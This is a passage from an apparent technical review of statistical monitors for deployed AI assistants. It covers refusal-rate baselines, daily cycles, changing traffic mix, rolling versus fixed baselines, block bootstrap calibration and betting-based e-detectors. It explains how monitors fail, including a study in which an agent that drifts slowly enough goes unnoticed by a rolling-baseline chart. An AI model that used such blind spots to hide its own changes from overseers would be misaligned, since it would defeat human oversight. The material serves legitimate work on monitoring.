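where $\varepsilon_t$ is new standard normal noise. The square root keeps the variance of $Z_t$ at 1 for any value of $a_t$. The distribution at a single time point therefore never changes, and any change that a detector reports is a false positive. In one set of records $a_t$ was always zero, which makes the data independent. In another it varied smoothly between 0.2 and 0.8, and in a third it alternated between 0.3 and 0.7.

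Cai and colleagues ran three existing detectors with a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. The detectors are based on a graph of nearest neighbours, kernel similarities, and distances between pairs of measurements, respectively. On independent data, they reported a change in 2% to 8.5% of records. On both kinds of dependent data, all three reported a change in every record, at every length tested. Cai and colleagues' new method, which estimates the variability from short stretches of the data, reported a change in 4% to 6.5% of records under all three conditions.

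The three detectors search a finished record once, so these figures are not ARLs. The study had no records with constant dependence, so it doesn't show how much of the failure came from the changes in $a_t$. Constant dependence alone might have caused the failure, because an autocorrelation of 0.5, the average value of $a_t$ in both dependent sets, triples the variance of a long average, and the dependence affected every coordinate at once.

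Real changes were hard to find among so many false ones. In records of 800 time points with three changes in the mean and an alternating $a_t$, the distance-based detector reported 225 changes on average. Cai and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 21-minute recording of neural activity in a mouse, where the existing detectors reported between 890 and 1,590 changes and the new method reported 50, although nobody knows the true number.

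### Daily and weekly cycles

Suppose the refusal rate varies smoothly between 1.8% at night and 2.2% in the afternoon, and the operator has correctly estimated the average as 2%. At the peak, the window statistic averages 1.1 instead of zero, and the monitor would give about one false alarm every 300 minutes if the rate stayed there. At the lowest rate, it would give fewer than one a year. Over the whole day, the monitor averages roughly one false alarm every 1,250 minutes, and about 90% of them occur in the eight hours around the peak.

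This cycle barely shows up in a check for autocorrelation, because it gives neighbouring minutes a correlation of only 0.06 and an estimate from one day of data has a standard error of about 0.03. The weak correlation still raises the false-alarm rate so much because it lasts for hours, so averaging over ten minutes barely reduces the cycle.

A drop in traffic can cause false alarms even if the refusal rate stays at 2%. If traffic falls at night from 600 requests a minute to 150, the standard deviation of the ten-minute average doubles. A fixed limit of 2.63% is then only 1.75 standard deviations above normal, which gives a false alarm about every 75 minutes. If the operator instead sets the limit at 158 refusals per ten minutes, the monitor becomes almost useless at night, because ten minutes then contain only 30 refusals on average and even a fivefold increase would not reach the limit.

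Many services have such cycles. Nixon and colleagues found that traffic was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings (in Universal Time) and lower overnight and at weekends throughout the year. Alibaba's traffic also peaked in the afternoon and fell sharply in the early morning. However, the global marketplace that Zhang and colleagues studied had no pronounced daily cycle in the number of requests, presumably because its users live in many time zones. The burstiness of its traffic still followed a clear daily pattern.

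Input and output lengths also vary with the time of day. Xiang and colleagues compared three periods of the day and found that average input length differed by a factor of up to 1.63 and average output length by up to 1.46. For one mid-sized model, outputs were 18% shorter in the afternoon than at midnight, while inputs were 13% longer. The output lengths roughly followed an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. If the responses were independent, an average over 6,000 of them would have a standard error of 1.3% of the mean. An 18% drop would then be about 14 standard errors, so a monitor that compared output length with a midnight baseline would raise an alarm every afternoon.

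### A changing mix of users and applications

The average refusal rate can change even if every user keeps the same habits. Suppose 10% of requests come from an application with a refusal rate of 6.5%, and the rest have a refusal rate of 1.5%, so the overall rate is 2%. If the application grows to 14% of the traffic, the overall rate rises to 2.2%, and the monitor gives a false alarm about every 300 minutes, as it did at the daily peak.

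Xiang and colleagues found that the average input to one of Alibaba's models became shorter between midnight and morning because one large customer, whose inputs were shorter than average, sent more requests. The lengths of that customer's own inputs stayed stable. More generally, they found that the largest customers mostly kept steady habits and that changes in how much each one sent explained most of the shifts in the combined traffic.

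On platforms that serve many models, the mix of models in use can change within minutes. *Prism* (2025) examined traffic from two commercial providers and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. Even in the steadiest of its four traces, the set of busy models changed 54 times an hour on average. If an operator pooled all these models' outputs into one stream, the stream's composition would change almost every minute.

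Leong tested the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor on safety-classifier scores for a more varied mix of harmless prompts, drawn from the safety dataset WildGuardMix, the conversation dataset OpenAssistant, programming questions, creative writing and multi-turn conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. When Leong recalibrated the threshold on a representative sample of the mixed traffic, the rate fell to 2.6%. If these rates are the shares of equally long streams that had a false alarm, and false alarms come at a constant rate, the varied mix cut the ARL to about a sixth.

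The size of the increase is uncertain. Leong calls the experiment exploratory because it covered only one classifier, DeBERTa, and used 3,768 prompts instead of the planned 5,000 or more. Leong also removed every prompt that the classifier scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing, and programming questions made up about 2% of the mix instead of the intended 15%. A live service can't discard the harmless prompts that its classifier misjudges, so real traffic could produce a larger increase. Leong's two results for CUSUM contradict each other. Its false-alarm rate approached 100% in one run but rose only from 6.1% to 6.6% in the other.

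The cause of the false alarms is less doubtful, since harmless creative writing gets different scores from other harmless prompts. Recalibrating on a new sample raises the threshold enough to tolerate this difference, but it works only while the mix of prompts stays close to that of the sample.

### Growth and learning

Unlike daily cycles, slow changes may never reverse. Suppose an assistant attracts users with more sensitive questions, and its refusal rate rises by 0.01 percentage points a week. After ten weeks the rate is 2.1%, and the monitor gives a false alarm about every 22 hours. After twenty weeks the rate is 2.2%, and false alarms occur about every five hours, day and night.

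If users instead learn to phrase requests to avoid refusals, the refusal rate may settle at 1.8%. False alarms then almost stop, but the monitor becomes less sensitive. A fault that adds one percentage point takes about 8 minutes to trigger an alarm instead of 6. A fault that adds 0.4 points takes about 300 minutes, but with a correct baseline it would trigger an alarm within an hour on average.

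In Nixon and colleagues' records, which run from April 2025 to April 2026, the median output fell from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100. A baseline for output length recorded in the first month would therefore have been badly wrong by the last. The number of models in use each day rose from fewer than 100 to more than 400, then fell somewhat, and newer models displaced those that had dominated at the start. People who joined later also tended to send longer inputs than earlier users.

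The median input length across all requests, by contrast, stayed fairly stable, so a frozen baseline can go out of date for one measurement while remaining usable for another. These figures combine thousands of models, and much of the fall in output length may have come from people switching models or using them for different tasks. The operator of a single assistant might see a smaller change.

### When there is no single baseline

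With a daily cycle, the expected wait for a false alarm depends on when monitoring starts. If the operator in the earlier example starts the monitor just as the refusal rate rises above 2%, the first false alarm comes after about 17 hours on average. If the operator starts it just as the rate falls below 2%, the average wait is about 28 hours, because the monitor first runs through the half of the cycle with fewer refusals. With slow growth, the expected wait also depends on how fast the service will grow, which nobody knows when setting the threshold.

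Real traffic also makes it less clear which alarms are false. At the daily peak, the true refusal rate is 2.2%, so the monitor correctly detects a difference from the 2% baseline. The operator considers the alarm false because the difference is expected and harmless. The formal definition of the ARL counts any departure from the baseline distribution as a change, even an expected and harmless one.

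Methods that allow for dependence between measurements still need a stable baseline. Boniece, Horváth and Trapani (2026), in *Online detection of distributional changes for time series in metric spaces*, develop a monitor for autocorrelated data that can use maximum mean discrepancy. They prove that it controls false alarms as the reference sample grows, even if monitoring continues indefinitely. But the proof requires both the distribution of each measurement and the pattern of dependence to stay the same as in the reference sample until the change. Cai and colleagues allow the dependence to vary over time but also assume that the distribution of a single measurement stays constant between changes. A daily cycle in the refusal rate violates that assumption.

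Xie suggests that calibration for language models may have to account for recent history, context, user population, the source of retrieved documents and model version. Normal behaviour would then mean a different refusal rate for each combination of these. If an operator could specify all those rates correctly, a false alarm would again have a clear meaning. Otherwise, the operator can still count the monitor's alarms in ordinary weeks, but the count predicts future false alarms only if later traffic resembles those weeks.

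## Adjusting the baseline to changing traffic

An operator can deal with ordinary changes in traffic by describing normal behaviour more accurately or by letting the baseline follow the traffic. Corrections that need no model of the traffic are a sensible first step, because they take little effort and stay useful whatever the operator adds later.

### Counting conversations and widening the limits

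A user who rephrases a refused request three times can add four refusals to the count, although all four come from one disagreement with the assistant. To limit this effect, the operator can compute the refusal rate within each conversation and average those rates, so that every conversation has equal weight. The operator can also compute a rate for each customer and average those. A script that sends 40 refused requests then counts as one customer among several hundred and can't trigger an alarm alone.

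Recording only whether a conversation contained a refusal is simpler, but the result depends on the conversation's length. If the assistant refuses each request independently with probability 2%, a three-turn conversation contains a refusal 5.9% of the time and a six-turn conversation 11.4%. If conversations became longer, it would therefore look as if the assistant had changed. Weighting customers equally can also hide a fault that affects only the largest customer, because the fault hardly moves the average even if that customer sends most of the requests.

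Whatever the unit, the counts will probably still vary more than the formula for independent data predicts. The operator can measure the actual variation by totalling the refusals in separate ten-minute periods during quiet weeks. If these totals have a variance of 169 instead of the expected 118, the ratio $\phi$ is 1.44, and the limit rises from 158 refusals to 166. A week contains 1,008 such periods, enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 2%. Single-minute counts can miss the extra variation, because their variance can match the formula even when neighbouring minutes are correlated.

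Simms, Charlett and colleagues (2025) make the same correction in *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system*, which describes the UK Health Security Agency's monitoring of daily COVID-19 cases in 316 English districts. Their model sets the variance at $\phi$ times the expected count and estimates $\phi$ from the data.

Widening the limits treats all the extra variation as noise, which makes the monitor less sensitive than it could be if some of that variation is predictable. Suppose the refusal rate cycles each day between a low of 1.8% at night and a high of 2.2%. Including the cycle in the variance raises the limit to about 2.80%. The night-time rate would then have to rise by 1 percentage point to reach the limit, compared with 0.6 points if the monitor used the night-time rate as its baseline.

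### Modelling the expected refusal rate

Let $N_i$ be the number of requests in minute $i$, $R_i$ the number of refusals, and $p_i$ the refusal rate that the operator expects at that time. The window statistic becomes

$$Z_t = \frac{\sum_{i=t-L+1}^{t}\left(R_i - N_i p_i\right)}{\sqrt{\phi\sum_{i=t-L+1}^{t}N_i p_i(1-p_i)}}.$$

The differences $R_i - N_i p_i$ are *residuals*, the part of each count that the model doesn't predict. Engineers call this kind of monitor a regression control chart. Its limits run parallel to the predicted values instead of staying flat.

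In the afternoon, the system receives 6,000 requests every ten minutes, with an expected refusal rate of 2.2%, or 132 refusals. With $h = 3.5$ and $\phi = 1$, the monitor raises an alarm at 172 refusals. At night, the system receives 1,500 requests every ten minutes, with an expected refusal rate of 1.8%, or 27 refusals, and the monitor raises an alarm at 46.

The simplest way to find $p_i$ is to average past refusal rates separately for each of the 168 hours of the week. Four weeks of traffic then provide 240 minutes for each hour. By the $\sqrt{L/m}$ rule for errors in the baseline, an estimate that is one standard error too low reduces the effective threshold from 3.5 to 3.3, which roughly doubles the false-alarm rate in that hour. A regression uses the data more economically:

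$$\ln p_i = \theta + \alpha_{\text{hour}(i)} + \delta_{\text{weekday}(i)}.$$

This has about 30 parameters instead of 168, but it assumes that the daily curve has the same shape on Saturdays as on Tuesdays. The operator can also add a term for public holidays. In *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019) tested several methods on simulated health data, including a regression with such a term. Among the methods with a specificity above 90%, this regression typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier than the others.

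Separate baselines for weekdays and weekends can improve detection when traffic has a strong weekly cycle, but can reduce it when the cycle is weak. Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009), in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, added artificial cases to real records of medical visits and compared methods that all gave alerts on 1% of days. At US military clinics, which had few visits at weekends, separate baselines raised the share of additions detected from 62% to 77%. When the expected count already allowed for the total number of visits that day, they raised it only from 79.4% to 82%. At hospital emergency departments, which had almost no weekly cycle, the split lowered detection from 64.8% to 62.1% because it forced the method to use older days. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* reports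 that the split made little difference to prediction errors in New York City's emergency-department data. The city kept the adjustment for total visits and dropped the split.

Dividing by total traffic can itself cause false alarms. In March 2021, English schoolchildren began taking regular COVID-19 tests, and the number of tests jumped. The share of positive tests fell, then rose when testing declined about a week later, and more districts received a red rating. In response, Simms and colleagues modelled case numbers without using the number of tests. A customer who sends a million harmless automated requests over a week would distort a refusal rate in the same way.

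The operator should also leave out any predictor that a fault would change. For example, if an update makes the assistant refuse more often, users will rephrase more requests. If the model uses the frequency of rephrased requests to predict the refusal rate, its prediction will also rise, and part of the increase in refusals will look normal.

### Holding the mix of traffic constant

When the mix of users or applications is what changes, the operator can monitor each segment separately or reweight the segments to a fixed mix. If $r_{k,t}$ is the refusal rate of segment $k$ in the current window and $w_k$ is its share of the reference sample, the reweighted rate is

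$$\tilde r_t = \sum_k w_k\, r_{k,t}.$$

In the earlier example, an application with a refusal rate of 6.5% grew from 10% to 14% of traffic, which raised the overall rate from 2% to 2.2%. With the original weights, the rate is $0.1 \times 6.5\% + 0.9 \times 1.5\% = 2\%$, as before. (Weighted conformal monitors, described later, use a similar correction for individual measurements.)

Reweighting becomes unreliable when a segment shrinks. If the application falls to 1% of traffic, only 60 of its requests arrive in ten minutes, but they still carry a tenth of the weight. The standard deviation of the reweighted rate then rises to about 0.35 percentage points, nearly twice that of the ordinary rate. A new application has no weight, so the operator also needs to monitor the traffic shares.

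Segments should reflect how traffic changes in practice. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, and text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. The shift came mainly from new users who differed from earlier ones. Changes in the whole population were about three times as large as those within individual users' histories.

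This is a reason to group users by when they joined. If the refusal rate rises among established users too, the arrival of new users can't explain that increase. But people also leave, and Hicke and Tomlinson found that the heavy users who remain had behaved differently from the beginning. A group defined by its joining date can therefore still change as its lighter users drop out.

Comparing segments with one another avoids the need to predict traffic. Mathieu, Lefèvre and colleagues (2021), in *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations*, faced a similar problem in monitoring 278 observatories, whose sunspot counts all follow the Sun's eleven-year cycle. They divided each observatory's count by a median across the network, which removed most of the cycle, then standardised the remaining deviations using observatories they judged stable. The monitor flagged a decline at one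 Japanese observatory around 1998. They traced it to a switch from visual counting to automatic counting from digital images, which missed small spots.

An operator can compare each server with the median server in the same way. If the system assigns requests to servers at random, changes in traffic affect all servers equally and cancel out in the comparison. The effects of an update installed on every server at once also cancel out, so this method can't detect faults that all servers share.

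### Calibrating on whole days or weeks

Even good residuals usually remain autocorrelated, so the operator can't set the threshold by shuffling individual minutes. A *block bootstrap* instead shuffles stretches of consecutive measurements:

1. Compute the residuals for a long period of normal traffic.
2. Draw blocks of consecutive residuals at random, with replacement, and join them into an artificial stream.
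3. Run the monitor on many such streams and measure its average run length (ARL).
4. Raise or lower the threshold until the ARL matches the target.

Blocks preserve the dependence within them but not across the joins. With a ten-minute window, nine windows straddle each join, which is 45% of all windows for 20-minute blocks and 0.6% for day-long blocks. Longer blocks preserve more of the dependence, but a record contains fewer of them, so they represent the mean and variance less well.

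Mathieu and colleagues choose roughly the shortest block length that reproduces most of the autocorrelation, increasing the length until the error in the reproduced autocorrelation stops falling noticeably. For the sunspot data they used 54 days, two rotations of the Sun, which is longer than most sunspots last. *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* (2020) points out that a fitted time-series model can replace the blocks if the autocorrelation is simple enough.

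A week is the natural block for a service with a weekly cycle. Song explains that permutation requires *exchangeable* units, meaning that their order makes no difference when nothing has changed. Mondays and Saturdays aren't exchangeable, but whole weeks may be if the service isn't growing.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, used real chat traffic to test weekly monitors for detecting groups of accounts with unusually similar requests. Thresholds set once on early weeks gave false alarms in 12% of later quiet weeks, against an intended 1%. Resampling individual accounts also failed, because it removed the coordination among ordinary users, such as students working on the same homework. Calibrating on whole past weeks, and comparing each week with the four before it, worked much better for one of the tests, which gave false alarms 0.7%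 of the time. The other tests still had false alarm rates of 2.9% to 14.2%. The successful test used a ratio computed within one group of accounts, so changes that affected all the traffic largely cancelled out.

These rates are uncertain because they come from only 24 test weeks. Khilar notes that even a monitor with no false alarms in 24 weeks could have a true rate of up to about 12%. The data came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson found an unusual number of heavy users and automated requests in it, so the rates might be quite different on another service.

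Calibration on whole weeks also needs a long record. If each week gives one value and all weeks are exchangeable, the next ordinary week's value has a one in nine chance of exceeding the highest of eight past values, far above a 1% rate. The refusal monitor has the same limitation with day-long blocks, because almost every window that resampling produces is already in the record. An ARL of one month therefore still requires about ten weeks of normal traffic. If the model has removed the daily cycle, blocks of a few hours may be enough, and the same record contains many more of them.

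Boniece and colleagues avoid choosing a block length by estimating the dependence from the reference sample and simulating their statistic from that estimate. If the dependence varies over time, the operator can use Cai and colleagues' method. It takes the difference between short stretches just before and just after each moment, multiplies these differences by random numbers, and sums them over the same windows as the real statistic. This reproduces the local variability without assuming that it stays constant. Because the method needs data from both sides of each moment, it suits finished records better than live monitoring.

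### A baseline that repeats

A regression for the refusal rate adjusts only the mean. The whole distribution of a measurement may change with the time of day, for example if a few very long answers appear mainly during office hours. Banerjee, Gurram and Whipps (2019), in *Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Detecting Changes in Statistically Periodic Random Processes*, therefore give every position in the cycle its own distribution. The measurements are independent, and their densities repeat after $T$ steps:

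$$f_{t+T} = f_t.$$

For measurements taken each minute with a weekly cycle, $T$ is 10,080. Estimating that many separate distributions is impractical, so Banerjee and colleagues suggest describing them with a few parameters that vary smoothly over the cycle.

An operator can use this model with a fixed window by converting each measurement $X_t$ to its rank among normal measurements from the same time of the week. If $F_t$ is the cumulative distribution for that time and the measurement is continuous, $U_t = F_t(X_t)$ is uniform between 0 and 1 as long as nothing has changed. A single Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor can then run all week, comparing the latest values of $U_t$ with the uniform distribution.

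Banerjee and colleagues instead use CUSUM with pre-change and post-change densities that depend on the current position in the cycle. They prove that the usual threshold of $\ln\gamma$ still guarantees an ARL of at least $\gamma$, and that for long ARLs no method has a substantially shorter worst-case delay. If the operator has a list of $M$ possible changes, running one CUSUM for each, with a threshold of $\ln(M\gamma)$, keeps the guarantee. *Quickest Change Detection in Statistically Periodic Processes with Unknown Post-Change Distribution* (2023) studies the case where the distribution after the change is unknown.

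Their formula for the delay is the same as for ordinary CUSUM, except that it averages the information per measurement over the whole cycle. That average is useful only for changes that take many cycles to detect. For an ARL of 7,700 minutes and a rise of one percentage point in the refusal rate, using each hour's information instead gives a delay of about 6 minutes in the afternoon and 21 minutes at night, when there are only 150 requests a minute.

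The guarantee depends on independence and on a cycle that repeats. A clock change moves users' habits by an hour, which shifts the expected refusal rate by about 0.05 percentage points at the steepest part of the daily cycle, enough to more than double the false-alarm rate at those times. The general shape of the cycle may be more stable, because the cycles that Nixon and colleagues observed persisted while chat requests became more common and an older type of request declined. An operator could therefore estimate the shape from a long record and the current level from recent weeks, although this finding concerns traffic volume and might not apply to refusal rates.

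### Fixed and rolling baselines

A *fixed baseline*, estimated once, eventually becomes outdated as the service grows. A *rolling baseline*, re-estimated from recent data, follows slow changes without a model of their cause. If the refusal rate rises by 0.01 percentage points a week, a baseline covering the previous week lags by about 0.005 points. A baseline covering the previous two hours also follows most of the daily cycle, which then shifts the window statistic by at most about 0.3 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 for a fixed baseline of 2%.

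*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compares fixed and re-estimated baselines on simulated groups of AI agents. Five agents, each a language model with its own memory, asked one another 50 questions. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. Helm and colleagues condensed all the agents' answers into one number per step and monitored it with a Shewhart chart. Fixed limits repeatedly triggered alarms as the agents learned, but the number stayed mostly within limits re-estimated from the latest 200 steps.

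They then made one agent start giving a meaningless stock answer to some questions. When the agent changed quickly, the rolling chart raised clear alarms. When it changed slowly enough, the limits moved with the group's behaviour and the chart raised few alarms, even though the other agents became less accurate.

The reason is simple arithmetic. For a measurement $S_t$ and a rolling estimate of the mean and standard deviation, the chart uses

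$$\frac{S_t - \hat\mu_t}{\hat\sigma_t}.$$

If a lasting change adds $\delta$ to every measurement, $\hat\mu_t$ also rises by $\delta$ once the whole baseline comes from after the change. The two shifts cancel, $\hat\sigma_t$ stays the same, and the chance of an alarm returns to its normal level. Helm and colleagues point out that CUSUM with a rolling baseline has the same weakness, because the problem comes from the baseline rather than the statistic.

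For a rolling chart, they prove under several assumptions that sufficiently slow harmful change can pass undetected. They conjecture that no monitor of any kind can both ignore all legitimate learning and detect every harmful change. The proof assumes that normal measurements are i.i.d., which was not true even in their simulations. In the experiments, they computed the monitored number from the whole run, including later steps that a live monitor wouldn't have. The cancellation doesn't depend on these details and would affect a refusal monitor too.

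A rolling baseline can absorb an abrupt shift before the monitor detects it. With a fixed baseline, the ten-minute monitor takes about 300 minutes to detect a rise from 2% to 2.2%. After 130 minutes, a rolling baseline covering the preceding two hours contains only data from after the rise, so the monitor will usually miss the rise. The baseline has to cover a period much longer than the time needed to detect the smallest shift that matters.

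Past incidents can also distort the baseline. If the refusal rate jumps to 5% for two hours, those hours raise the average of a one-day baseline to 2.25%, which can hide a smaller fault later that day. The operator can exclude periods with confirmed faults, or give unusual days less weight, as Simms and colleagues' method does. When a day's standardised residual exceeds 2.58, the day's weight falls in proportion to the inverse square of the residual. If the operator excluded everything unusual, the baseline could never adapt to a legitimate change.

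### Gaps and paired baselines

Leaving a gap between the baseline and the window gives the monitor more time before it absorbs a change. With a gap of $g$ measurements and a baseline of $m$, the estimated mean is

$$\hat\mu_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=t-L-g-m+1}^{t-L-g} X_i.$$

After a lasting shift, the baseline contains no shifted data for $L+g$ measurements, then absorbs the shift over the next $m$. Two of the public-health methods that Noufaily and colleagues describe differ mainly in the gap $g$. Both compare today's count with a seven-day average, but one uses the seven days just before today and the other leaves a two-day gap. Tokars and colleagues also used a two-day gap, so that the start of an outbreak wouldn't raise the baseline. Simms and colleagues tested the latest 14 days against a baseline from 15 to 56 days earlier. A longer gap delays the absorption but doesn't prevent it, and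 it makes the baseline older, so ordinary growth causes more false alarms.

Running a fixed and a rolling baseline side by side preserves a record of the total change. The combination of alarms also helps show what happened:

| Fixed baseline | Rolling baseline | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | A recent abrupt shift away from the original baseline |
| Alarm | No alarm | Slow change, or an older shift that the rolling baseline has absorbed |
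| No alarm | Alarm | A sudden return towards the original baseline, for example after a long fault |
| No alarm | No alarm | No detectable change |

If both baselines can trigger immediate alarms, each needs a threshold of about 3.69 to keep the joint ARL the same. Alternatively, the operator can use the rolling baseline for immediate alarms and compare each week's average refusal rate with the fixed one. At 600 requests a minute, a week contains about six million requests, so if requests are independent, the weekly average has a standard error of less than 0.01 percentage points. Almost any real change will be statistically detectable, so the limit should depend on how much change the operator is willing to accept, such as 0.3 percentage points. When the weekly average differs from the fixed baseline by more than that limit, someone can investigate and decide whether to approve a new fixed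 baseline.

A fixed baseline is easier to maintain for probe prompts, because traffic growth and new users don't affect them. An operator can keep a fixed baseline for the probes until the next approved update and use a rolling one for live traffic.

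## Monitors that accumulate evidence instead of using a fixed window

Every threshold so far has come from a formula or a simulation of how one statistic behaves on normal traffic. Monitors based on betting need no such formula or simulation. Like CUSUM, they accumulate evidence over time and need no window length, but their threshold follows directly from the ARL the operator wants.

### Betting against the baseline

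A hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on every request that the assistant will refuse it. Let $X_t$ be 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. With a normal refusal rate of 2%, the return is $r_t = X_t - 0.02$, and a bet of size $\lambda_t$ multiplies the gambler's wealth by $1 + \lambda_t r_t$. The bet may depend on earlier requests but not on the next one, and it must be small enough that the wealth can't become negative.

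With a bet of 0.51, a refusal multiplies the wealth by about 1.5 and any other response multiplies it by about 0.99. At a refusal rate of 2%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the gambler expects no gain. At a rate of 3% and 600 requests a minute, the wealth typically grows by a factor of 3.8 each minute. Large wealth is therefore evidence that the rate has risen above 2%.

If nothing has changed, the probability that the wealth ever reaches $c$ is at most $1/c$, by an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. A monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. But *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) points out that such a monitor typically gets slower to detect a change the longer it runs, because the gambler loses money while nothing changes. The average wealth stays at one only because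 a few lucky streaks produce enormous wealth. In the refusal example, the typical wealth shrinks by a factor of 3.2 in every normal minute. If the refusal rate rises to 3% after one normal hour, the gambler needs about 53 minutes just to recover the original unit.

### The e-detector

The remedy is to start a new gambler with a fresh unit at every step and add up everyone's wealth. If they all place the same bets, the total is

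$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda_t r_t), \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

The 1 in the first bracket is the new gambler's money. Some gambler has always started just before the change, so earlier losses no longer delay the alarm. This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which dates from the 1960s.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, generalise it. An *e-detector* is a nonnegative quantity $M_t$, computed from the data up to time $t$, that satisfies

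$$\mathbb{E}_\infty[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau]$$

for every stopping time $\tau$. In betting terms, $\tau$ units have entered the game by time $\tau$, and no rule for when to stop lets the gamblers hold more than that on average. If the monitor raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$, then $M_\tau$ is at least $1/\alpha$ at the alarm, so

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} \le \mathbb{E}_\infty[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau] = \text{ARL}.$$

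If the alarm might never come, the ARL is infinite and the bound still holds. For an ARL of 7,700 minutes, the operator sets the threshold at 7,700. Each minute, the operator starts one new gambler and multiplies the total by the factors from that minute's 600 requests. A rise to 3% then triggers an alarm after about six or seven minutes.

This monitor's actual ARL is about 20,000 minutes, or two weeks, which is well above 7,700 minutes. With fair bets, the ARL equals the average total at the moment of the alarm. One busy minute can multiply the total several times, so the total usually jumps well past the threshold. An operator who knew the baseline exactly could simulate the monitor and lower the threshold to about 2,900, but the alarm would come less than a minute sooner.

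The bound can be much looser for the CUSUM version, which tracks the richest gambler's wealth instead of the total. Shin and colleagues give the extreme case of gamblers who never bet. Their total reaches 7,700 at minute 7,700, but the richest always has one unit, so the CUSUM version never raises an alarm. Shin and colleagues recommend using the total when the operator cannot calculate a tighter threshold.

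An e-detector also limits early false alarms. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that with a threshold of $b$,

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\tau \le \sigma) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_\infty[\sigma]}{b}$$

for any monitoring period $\sigma$, even one whose length depends on the data. If a team monitors until its next release, a day later on average, the chance of a false alarm before then is at most $1{,}440/7{,}700$, or 19%. For a fixed period, this is the condition that *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* adds to the ARL. Ramdas also proves the converse, that any alarm rule satisfying the inequality for every such period is an e-detector with a threshold.

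### How much the guarantee assumes

The proof requires only that the expected return, given everything that has happened so far, is zero or less until the change, so the data need not be i.i.d. or come from a known distribution. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with the points by which the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, won or lost each game from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that the team's normal average margin was at most −1 and that no margin exceeded 80 points. With a threshold of 1,000 games, the monitor detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned.

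This flexibility helps with daily cycles. If the refusal rate normally varies between 1.8% and 2.2%, the operator can use $r_t = X_t - 0.022$, and the bound on the ARL holds all day without a model of the cycle. The monitor then takes about 11 minutes instead of 7 to detect a rise to 3%, and it no longer treats a rise from 1.8% to 2.2% at night as a change.

Rephrased requests still break the guarantee, because the chance of a refusal just after another refusal can be far above 2.2%. The operator can reduce this problem by betting once per conversation, when it ends, on the share of its requests that the assistant refused. The guarantee then requires the expected share, given all earlier conversations, to stay below the chosen limit.

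### Learning what to bet on

For text or images, the operator often knows neither what will change nor the normal average of the quantity that changes. Zhou and colleagues estimate that average from a calibration set $Z_1,\dots,Z_m$ of normal measurements:

$$r_t = f_t(X_t) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_t(Z_i).$$

The score $f_t$ can be different at every step. The monitor chooses it before $X_t$ arrives, as follows:

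1. Estimate when a change most likely happened in the stream so far.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish the measurements after that moment from those before it.
3. Use the classifier's output as $f_t$, and bet that the next measurement will resemble the later group.

If nothing has changed, the classifier has learned only noise, and betting on noise gains nothing on average. The classifier must not train on the calibration set, or it could give those measurements unusually low scores and make new scores look high by comparison.

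Zhou and colleagues prove that the average run length (ARL) reaches its target as $m$ grows, assuming independent measurements. In simulations, 30 calibration measurements kept the ARL above every target up to 10,000, but with 10 measurements it fell short of the highest target. *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) also proves a limit on the detection delay for another detector that bets with classifiers.

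The result for 30 measurements is less reassuring for an individual operator. In one simulation, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.22 and the bet was 0.5. If the calibration average is one standard error too low, every bet has a small advantage, and by a rough calculation the total passes 10,000 after about 350 normal measurements. Other calibration sets have the opposite error and give very long run lengths, which raise the average. A monitor that keeps changing $f_t$ should be less vulnerable, since the error differs from one score to the next.

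*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) deals with estimation error differently. It uses betting to stop an AI agent's run early when the run is likely to fail. Because the method has to estimate the odds, it sets the threshold from the highest wealth reached in each of a set of successful runs instead of using $1/\alpha$. Limiting false alarms to 5% of successful runs, with 95% confidence, takes at least 59 such runs.

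#### The three experiments

Zhou and colleagues also tested their monitors on photographs of seabirds, in addition to the restaurant reviews and clinical notes described earlier. The combination in the table averages the totals from the embedding monitor and the question monitor.

| Stream | Change | Measurements before and after | Fastest adaptive monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Mentions of ambiance rise from 52% to 88% | 50 and 300 | Questions |
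| Birds | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | 50 and 300 | Combination |
| Birds | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | 50 and 300 | Combination |
| Clinical notes | Known update, with notes from 60 days on either side | 100 and 150 | Combination and embeddings |

The adaptive monitors were generally faster than monitors with a fixed measure. But for yellow bills, a fixed monitor that used the right description of the change was among the next fastest after the combination and the questions. For white crowns, the language model sometimes generated a question about whether the bird had a dark crown, which works just as well because the answers still shift, but in the opposite direction. After the scribe's update, the questions showed that doctors were deleting less. In one stream, they removed unnecessary content from 68% of notes, down from 91%.

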